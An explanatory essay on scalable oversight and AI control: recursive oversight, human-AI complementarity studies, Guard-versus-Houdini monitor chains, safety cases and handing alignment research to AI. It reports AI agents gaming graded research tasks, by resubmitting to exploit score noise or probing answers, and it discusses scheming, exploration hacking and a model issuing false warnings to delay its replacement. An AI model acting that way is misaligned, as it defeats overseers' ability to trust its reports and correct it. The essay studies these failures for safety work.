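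*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) introduced recursive reward modeling, which uses AI helpers to judge finished work. People first train a simple system by rating its output. That system then helps them rate the output of a more capable one, which helps them rate the next. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, people could have helpers summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Because the new system learns to earn high ratings rather than to imitate its judges, it could in principle write better novels than any of them.

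The list of things to check has to be complete, because training can make the system worse in any respect the list omits. If no helper looks for plagiarism, the system may learn to plagiarize. The paper suggests having another model look for gaps in the list. It leaves open whether small mistakes by one system lead to larger ones in the next.

Overseers also need to know when to trust the helper. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with a helper trained on level one, and so on. A system might recognize a task's level better than its overseers do, and behave well only on tasks they can judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and the helpers also inspect the model itself during training.

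In weak-to-strong generalization, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, without helpers, and hope it will outperform its teacher. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on language tasks the result usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This is likely because GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge and the weak answers mainly showed it what the task was. *EnsemW2S* (2024) improved the training signal by combining several weak teachers. But a strong model can also learn its teacher's mistakes, and an overseer with no correct answers can't easily tell whether it has.

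### People with AI helpers

All these proposals assume that a person with a helper judges better than a person alone. Early experiments were encouraging. In a study Leike describes, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions better than either the assistant or people alone. Later results were more mixed. People working with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, did no better than CriticGPT alone.

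In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied which kind of help works best. An AI system and human raters checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, and the raters' majority votes were correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were correct 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

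Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so these gains may be slightly overstated. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

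*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows the danger more clearly. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people voting without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. The groups and Claude made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

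On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted groups answered correctly 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons. The assisted groups' overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. In another version, Gemini split each question into parts, which people answered or corrected. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

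Overall accuracy was higher when the questions were split, but people caught about 40% fewer of the AI's mistakes, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well they oversee it. One reason may be that Gemini filled in most of the answers. On a set of questions about different cultures, it answered 96% of the parts, and people mostly reviewed its work. The study compared groups without establishing that the help caused the differences, but the pattern is consistent with the warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that people may always defer to an assistant that gives them a persuasive answer.

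Combining the answers afterwards didn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources. Even with the best rule for each, choosing between the human and AI answers was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better of the two. For now, it seems safest to give people evidence and hide the verdict. Asking them to record their own answer before they see the AI's may also help, though Shi and colleagues haven't tested this.

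### Dividing the work among specialists

Some questions need more expertise than any one person has. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) ask each specialist only to rule out answers in their own field. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure the problem isn't the heart.

Suppose an AI chooses among four diagnoses for each of many patients. For each patient, the overseer picks one of the four at random and asks the relevant specialist about it. If the specialist rules it out, the overseer checks whether the AI chose it. A wrong AI answer is one of three wrong diagnoses, so it has a one in three chance of being the one ruled out. If the AI chose the excluded diagnosis for 10% of these patients, it was therefore wrong about roughly 30% of them. With K options and a share q of answers that avoid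 the excluded option, the estimate is

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

This gives 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, in the example. Nobody has to know any of the correct diagnoses, but matching the precision of an estimate from known answers takes about 3.9 times as many judgments in this case, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists from known answers, so they didn't test how often real specialists rule out the right diagnosis. The method measures average accuracy. It can expose a wrong answer for one patient, but an answer that avoids the excluded diagnosis may still be wrong.

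An overseer can also split up the instructions before the AI starts work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a vague request for a website into a tree of small decisions. The user settled each one by choosing or ranking options or by answering "don't know". The resulting plans met more of the user's hidden requirements. The largest gain, 54%, was over plans made through ordinary conversation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worse than plans Gemini made without consulting the user. The gain over Gemini's plans made without consultation was 19%, and the same comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a gain of only about 4%. Another model simulated most of the users.

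### How far a chain of monitors can reach

Several of these proposals end in a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how likely such a chain is to work. They treat each step as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually stronger model, called the Houdini, which tries to escape oversight.

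They use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal and a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Each model has one rating as Guard, another as Houdini, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. Engels and colleagues had many models play each other and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability. These lines can level off, because a model that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly can't improve.

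The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain succeeds when the final system's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Role that gains more from general ability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | Guard | 51.7% |
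| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction that a model has added to a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would pick the right side in half of single debates. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their malfunctions worked. They were no better at hiding the ones that did.

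The overseer has to choose how many steps a chain should have. With more steps, each Guard faces an opponent closer to its own ability, but every step has to succeed. Take a game that favors the Guard by 600 points, so that it beats an equally capable Houdini 97% of the time. Suppose the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first Guard, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. With one step, the Houdini's advantage is 1,000 − 600 = 400 points. With two, each Houdini is 500 points more capable than its Guard, so the Guard has a 100-point advantage.

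| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 6 | 92% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Six steps work best here, but oversight still fails 38% of the time. If the game didn't favor the Guard, each extra step would lower the success rate, from 0.3% with one step to about 0.004% with ten. A developer should therefore look first for forms of oversight that favor the overseer, since adding steps can't make up for a game that favors the other side.

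These figures are useful for comparing designs but shouldn't be read as forecasts. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains from the fitted lines. The models tried to deceive only because a prompt told them to, and most are now far behind the best ones. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a Houdini that loses becomes a trustworthy Guard at the next step. Catching a model in a lie doesn't make it honest, so this last assumption may be the weakest.

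Even a reliable chain becomes risky when a developer uses it repeatedly. If each use has a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, 69 uses have a 50% chance of causing one. At one use a month, that takes less than six years.

### How errors build up

The same arithmetic applies when people split up a single judgment. If a conclusion needs 500 small judgments and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

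Errors can grow even faster when a model trains on its own combined answers. Suppose a helper is right 99% of the time and each larger question needs five correct answers from it. The combined answers are then right 95% of the time. If a model learns to match them and then answers five parts of a still larger question, the result is right 78% of the time. One more round reduces this to 28%. Christiano and colleagues saw a much milder loss in their puzzles, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level.

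Repeating the judgments helps a great deal when the errors are random slips:

| People judging each part, by majority vote | Chance that all 500 parts are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 99.5% |

But if 0.1% of the questions mislead everyone who answers them, the chance that all 500 answers are right can't exceed 0.999^500, or 61%, however many people vote. Using different kinds of judges can reduce such correlated errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people's mistakes overlapped less with AI models' mistakes than two AI models' mistakes overlapped with each other.

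A conclusion may also be correct even if some of the judgments behind it are wrong. With one judge per part, about five of the 500 judgments will be wrong on average, and there is about a 99% chance that no more than ten are. If any ten errors would leave the conclusion unchanged, the overseer may not need to repeat any judgments.

Checks between the parts can catch errors that a vote would miss. One of Christiano's puzzles was to find the shortest route through a network. The program that split up the question checked that each proposed next stop was connected to the current one, and gave no answer if it wasn't.

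Having more people answer each part of a split question can't make up for a part that is missing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split up questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively in a conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the parts were about gardening advice and none was about deception, so people could have answered every part correctly without improving the verdict.

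### Whether an intuition has parts

Recursive oversight depends on people being able to divide a hard judgment into parts they can assess. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is less demanding than it sounds, because the division doesn't have to be efficient or complete. If ten copies of a model working with a person do even 10% better than one copy, the model has something to learn from. Companies already solve problems that no single employee could solve, and copies of a model can work together without career concerns or office politics.

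The comparison with companies is only partly reassuring. A company can find out it was wrong when a bridge cracks or customers leave, but an overseer needs recursive oversight most when no such signal will arrive in time. Companies also rely on experts whose judgment nobody has split up. For example, hospitals don't ask radiologists to break a diagnosis into steps that staff without medical training can check.

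An overseer checking the AI system that detects early disease in a photograph of a retina could cut the photograph into 1,000 small squares and ask doctors whether each looks normal. The doctors might correctly say yes every time even if the eye is diseased, because the sign of disease could be a slight difference between blood vessels on opposite sides of the eye. Using more squares or more doctors wouldn't reveal that difference, because someone would have to think of comparing the vessels.

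A supporter of decomposition could reply that the AI should suggest the comparison. If its output identifies the ratio of two vessel widths as important, a technician can measure the ratio and a doctor can test whether it predicts disease. The intuition can then be split into parts, although the overseer still needs outcomes from real patients to know whether the ratio means anything. But the system may rely on thousands of faint features that mean little individually, in which case it can't provide a short list of measurements.

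Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that whether splitting a question helps depends on the task. Splitting raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on a test about long texts and by 10 points on one about facts that people could look up. It made no difference on three tests of detecting deception, and lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. This pattern fits the idea that expert intuition is hard to divide into smaller judgments, but it is weak evidence. The results come from only 122 questions across eight tests, a small model chose how to split them, and the human participants weren't experts.

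Dividing a judgment can also hide a fault in how the parts fit together. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported thruster force in imperial units and another expected metric ones. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic in either program alone could have found nothing wrong. An overseer can add questions about combinations of parts, but 500 parts form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. Helpers can check many of these, but a person has to trust them about which ones matter. A deceptive AI system could spread a fault across several parts, or use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can feasibly locate.

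The same problem arises with the 500 judgments, even though they have no hidden connection. Each is 99% likely to be right, so a careful person would accept each one, yet the claim that all 500 are right is almost certainly false. An overseer who records each part only as "accepted" loses the small doubts that add up to this result, so every answer should be passed to the next level with its probability.

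Overseers can plant flaws to test whether a way of splitting judgments misses such faults, as they would to test human reviewers. Leike recommends randomly giving each judge either the original or the flawed copy. For recursive oversight, some of the flaws should show only when parts are compared, such as two chapters that give different dates for the same event. If judges who see the whole work find these flaws more often than judges who see it in pieces, splitting the work removes information the overseer needs.

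## An AI's assurance that a system is safe: combining weak evidence

A fault that can be found only by comparing the parts of a piece of work is especially dangerous when those parts are hundreds of safety experiments. Suppose an AI company asks its current model, Agent 1, whether its successor, Agent 2, is safe to use. Agent 1 runs 400 experiments and reports that Agent 2 is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. This is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

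The report can't come with a proof certificate, because nobody knows how to write "not scheming" as a formal statement about a network of billions of numbers. Registered predictions can test Agent 2's ordinary behavior, but the most important prediction is about what it would do with a real chance to take over the company's computers, and the company can't test that by giving it the chance. Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Other AI models could review the 400 experiments, but they may be copies or close relatives of Agent 1 and miss whatever it missed.

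### Whether to hand over the research

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has long been hopeful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. His more recent *Alignment is not solved* (2026) adds that people need only a model that they can trust and that does alignment research as well as they do. They could still read its work, since it would be in their own field, and the model, instead of people, could then work out how to align an AI far more capable than humans. If the model had poor judgment about what to study, they could have it try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results many times.

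Leike concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard for a good answer. A reader of his post replied that repeating a result doesn't help if the same model makes the same mistake each time. The reader added that small judgments, such as what to plot and which patterns look interesting, occur throughout a project, so nobody can separate them out and check them.

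Carlsmith takes a position in between. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He hopes AI systems can do much of this work, and that the results will help people automate conceptual research, which is harder to check.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that research done by AI systems could mislead people disastrously even if no AI tried to sabotage it. They expect AI errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

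Other sciences usually recover from errors. Many physicists in the 19th century believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory counted against it. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a company that wrongly trusts Agent 2 may not get a second chance. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that research on making AI more capable is easier, because its results show up in measures such as revenue and a failed attempt can be repeated. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover might also seem to go well at first and make people complacent.

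### Experiments that graded the research

Experiments from 2026 show how well AI systems do alignment research when somebody can score the results. In the first, announced in April in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people on their team reached 0.23 after seven days. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

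The score overstates the agents' success. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, they changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose to find the correct answer.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports that similar agents reduced ten known faults in small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents never saw. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers contributed ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. This comparison favors the agents, because the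 human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning method was the best of about 150.

Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The true number could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed each case.

Both experiments gave the agents a fairly good measure to aim at. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research group Arcadia Impact, one of which had only a poor measure. In that one, Claude agents had to gather evidence for a claim about AI safety researchers and write a blog post, which an AI judge graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had noticed that the grades varied at random, so they kept resubmitting the same text to get a high one.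 The instructions may have encouraged this by telling them which conclusion to defend.

The people in charge overrated some of the work and underrated some. One researcher thought that every agent on another project had done well, but one agent had submitted more than ten near-copies to take advantage of noise in the score. A researcher also dismissed a rerun of the blog post project that turned out to contain some real research. In the most successful project, the agents reached the top score almost immediately and, with nothing more to gain from it, made up harder tests of their own.

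Agent 1's report is more like the blog post than the scored experiments, because no hidden test can show whether Agent 2 deserves trust. The overseer can still ask what the conclusion is based on.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists the assumptions that connect them. Engineers have long written safety cases for dangerous equipment.

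Suppose a company wants to show that its AI system can recommend drug doses in a hospital without causing an overdose. It might claim that the software never recommends more than the maximum dose for the weight entered, and support this with a formal proof. It might also claim that nurses enter the right weight, and support this with a trial on the wards. The safety case should list possible defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the evidence. For example, if some of the hospital's scales show pounds instead of kilograms, the software could recommend an overdose even if the proof is correct.

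*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from other industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have tended to treat it as a justification that a developer writes once the system exists, when the developer has a strong reason to want to conclude that the system is safe.

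### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive a paper and reset the data center. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. To prevent this, the developers train the agent through prover-estimator debate and continue the training while it is in use.

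The argument has four main claims, and all of them have to hold:

| Claim | Evidence the developer would need | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can | A proof that good debaters are feasible, signs that training has leveled off, and evidence that the agent isn't holding back | Nobody has a reliable way to show that the agent isn't holding back |
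| Agents that debate well give correct answers, with few exceptions | A proof about the debate rules, and trials of human judges on questions with known answers | Nobody knows how often small errors would change a conclusion, or which biases the judges share |
| The agent stays as honest in use as it was in training | Records showing that training continues often enough and reaches every copy | This works only if a few mistakes can't do great harm |
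| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and a calculation showing that the agent can't take that many | Subtle sabotage might build up over many runs |

The gap in the first row may be the most serious. A model could avoid trying certain arguments, so that training never rewards them and people never see them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One proposed test freezes the agent and keeps training its opponent. If the agent's score hardly falls, it was probably already debating as well as it could. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a dependable test a major gap, but they hope that studying the model's internals will lead to better ones.

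They had no evidence that conclusions would still hold despite small errors, so they left that box blank in the second row of their diagram. They also relied on the theorem about prover-estimator debate, which had not yet appeared and limits errors only on average.

For the fourth claim, the evidence would have to limit the errors in each run, not just the average. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But a scheming agent with the same average could take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others.

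Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques and covers only settings where a few mistakes can't do great harm. They suggest combining it with independent arguments, such as tests of the agent's behavior and studies of its internals. Together, several flawed arguments might make a decent safety case.

### When three checks count as one

The combined strength of several weak checks depends on whether they miss the same unsafe systems. Suppose each of three checks passes every safe system and 20% of unsafe ones, so a safe system is 5 times as likely to pass a given check as an unsafe one. If the checks are independent, an unsafe system passes all three only 0.8% of the time, and a safe system is 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, times as likely to pass them all. If the same 20% of unsafe systems pass every check, the second and third passes add no evidence, and a safe system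 is still only 5 times as likely to pass all three.

Most real cases fall somewhere between. Suppose a share s of unsafe systems can recognize any test and behave well during it, while the checks are independent for the rest. If each check still passes 20% of unsafe systems overall, n passes favor safety by

1 / (s + (1 − s)qⁿ), where q = (0.2 − s) / (1 − s)

The last column of the table assumes that the overseer thought safe and unsafe equally likely before the checks.

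| Unsafe systems that fool every check | Ratio after three passes | Ratio after ten passes | Chance that the system is safe after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 9.8 million | 99.2% |
| 1% | 59 | 100 | 98.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 20 | 94.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 90.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 83.3% |

If just 1% of unsafe systems would pass every check, the value of three passes falls by more than half, and no number of further passes can raise the ratio above 100. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each find no sign of scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong, and an eleventh based on it would add little evidence.

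Dependence matters much less for claims that all have to be true, like the four in the debate sketch. If an overseer is 90% sure of each claim, the chance that all four are true is 66% if they are independent, and between 60% and 90% however they are related. An overseer should therefore worry most about dependence where the safety case presents several pieces of evidence as backups for one another.

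### Finding the shared weakness

An overseer can list what each piece of evidence assumes, then cross out one assumption at a time to see how much evidence remains. If 350 of Agent 1's 400 experiments depend on the assumption that the model can't tell it is being tested, those 350 should count as little more than one. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that safety engineers use to record how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

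Comparing the checks in pairs can miss a dependence among all three. Suppose an unsafe system passes either all three checks or exactly one of them, and each of the four possible results is equally likely. The system passes each check half the time and any two checks a quarter of the time, as it would if the checks were independent. But it passes all three a quarter of the time, twice as often as it would if they were independent.

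It is better to measure how often unsafe models pass all the checks together. Developers can deliberately train models to be unsafe in known ways and run all three checks on each. If 12 out of 100 such models pass all three, and safe models always pass, three passes favor safety by only about 8 to 1. If none of the 100 passes all three, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the ratio is above about 33 to 1. Supporting a ratio of 125 to 1 with the same confidence would take about 375 unsafe models, none of which passes all three. Even then, the result applies to Agent 2 only if any faults it has resemble the planted ones.

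A fourth behavioral test by Agent 1 probably adds less than evidence from an independent source, such as a probe of Agent 2's internals by another company or a review by people who haven't seen Agent 1's conclusions. But sources of evidence can stop being independent as models improve. If Agent 2 were the first model able to manipulate its own training, every experiment that had assumed this was impossible would become doubtful at the same time.

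The amount of evidence is also a problem, because nobody can trace the connections among thousands of papers. An overseer could ask Agent 1 to pick the ten most important, but would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection found. A second agent would see only those studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to help find them.

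### What to do when the evidence falls short

Suppose using Agent 2 would bring a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't. Using it makes sense only if the chance that it is safe is above 100/101, or about 99%. According to the table, three independent passes would be enough, but not if 1% of unsafe systems fool every check.

The simplest response is to reject the claim, but this also turns away safe systems. Among 1,000 systems that each have a 98.3% chance of being safe, the overseer would reject about 983 safe ones to avoid 17 unsafe ones. With these stakes, rejecting them all is the right choice, because it gives up 983 units of benefit to avoid 1,700 units of loss. If an unsafe system caused a loss of only 20, rejecting them all would do more harm than good. Rejecting a claim can also reduce safety. If Agent 1 has found a training method that makes models more honest,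 rejecting its claim leaves less honest models in use.

The overseer could accept a narrower claim, for example that Agent 2 can write code that people review before anyone runs it. Narrow claims suit AI systems because their abilities are uneven. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one that was beyond it. However, a narrow permission rules out wider uses, some of which may be safe. Someone also has to watch for drift, and often no one does. The same paper cites a review that found only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the US included a study to monitor the device after release.

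Another option is to use Agent 2 only where people can undo its mistakes. The total harm is then at most roughly the harm from its worst single decision multiplied by the number of decisions it makes before someone steps in. If no decision can lose more than $1,000 and people review the system after every 200 decisions, the limit is $200,000. This approach slows the work and requires a lot of review. Some mistakes also only seem reversible. A company can withdraw a false safety paper, but by then it may have trained three more models using the paper's method.

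Waiting makes sense if better evidence is coming. Another year of similar experiments may add almost nothing, as the table's two ratio columns show, while a new way to detect exploration hacking could change the decision. Waiting also delays the benefits and may let less careful developers move ahead. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) concludes that handing over safety work in a hurry carries huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better. If a company can't gain more time, the post suggests that the best remaining strategy is probably to hand over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. It also describes partial handovers, in which people rely on AI for some tasks and keep control of others.

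### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a system is safe, the decision to use it depends on who has the burden of proof. The system stays out of use if developers must show that it is safe, but it can be used if critics must show that it is dangerous.

There are good reasons to put the burden on developers. They have the model, the logs and the failed experiments, and they collect much of the profit while other people share the harm. The main objection is that a standard nobody can meet is in effect a ban, and nobody can yet complete the debate sketch, even for the fairly safe setting it covers. A developer who is held to this standard may also fall behind one who isn't. Redwood Research says that in an ideal world, developers would need something like a safety case before building more capable systems, but thinks this is unlikely to happen. A co-author of *Types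 of handoff to AIs* goes further in a comment on the post, saying that it may be right to hand over trust to AI systems despite a serious chance that they are scheming, if the alternatives are worse.

This argument is weakest when a developer makes it about its own product, because the developer helped create the rush. An overseer should at least ask for evidence that the alternatives are worse, and treat that comparison as a separate claim with its own uncertainty.

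The two sides can also share the burden of proof. The developer presents a safety case with its assumptions, and a critic gives a specific reason it might be wrong. The developer has to answer that objection even if nobody has proved it, but a vague worry can't block a system forever. However, an AI could write a 5,000-page safety case overnight, and critics might need months to read it. The overseer can limit the length of the case and have the developer pay for critics whom the overseer chooses.

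A warning needs much less support than an assurance. With the stakes above, a 1% chance that Agent 2 is unsafe is enough to justify holding it back. So if Agent 1 reports a danger, the company should pause first and check the report afterwards. It still has to check, because a scheming Agent 1 could use false warnings to delay its own replacement.
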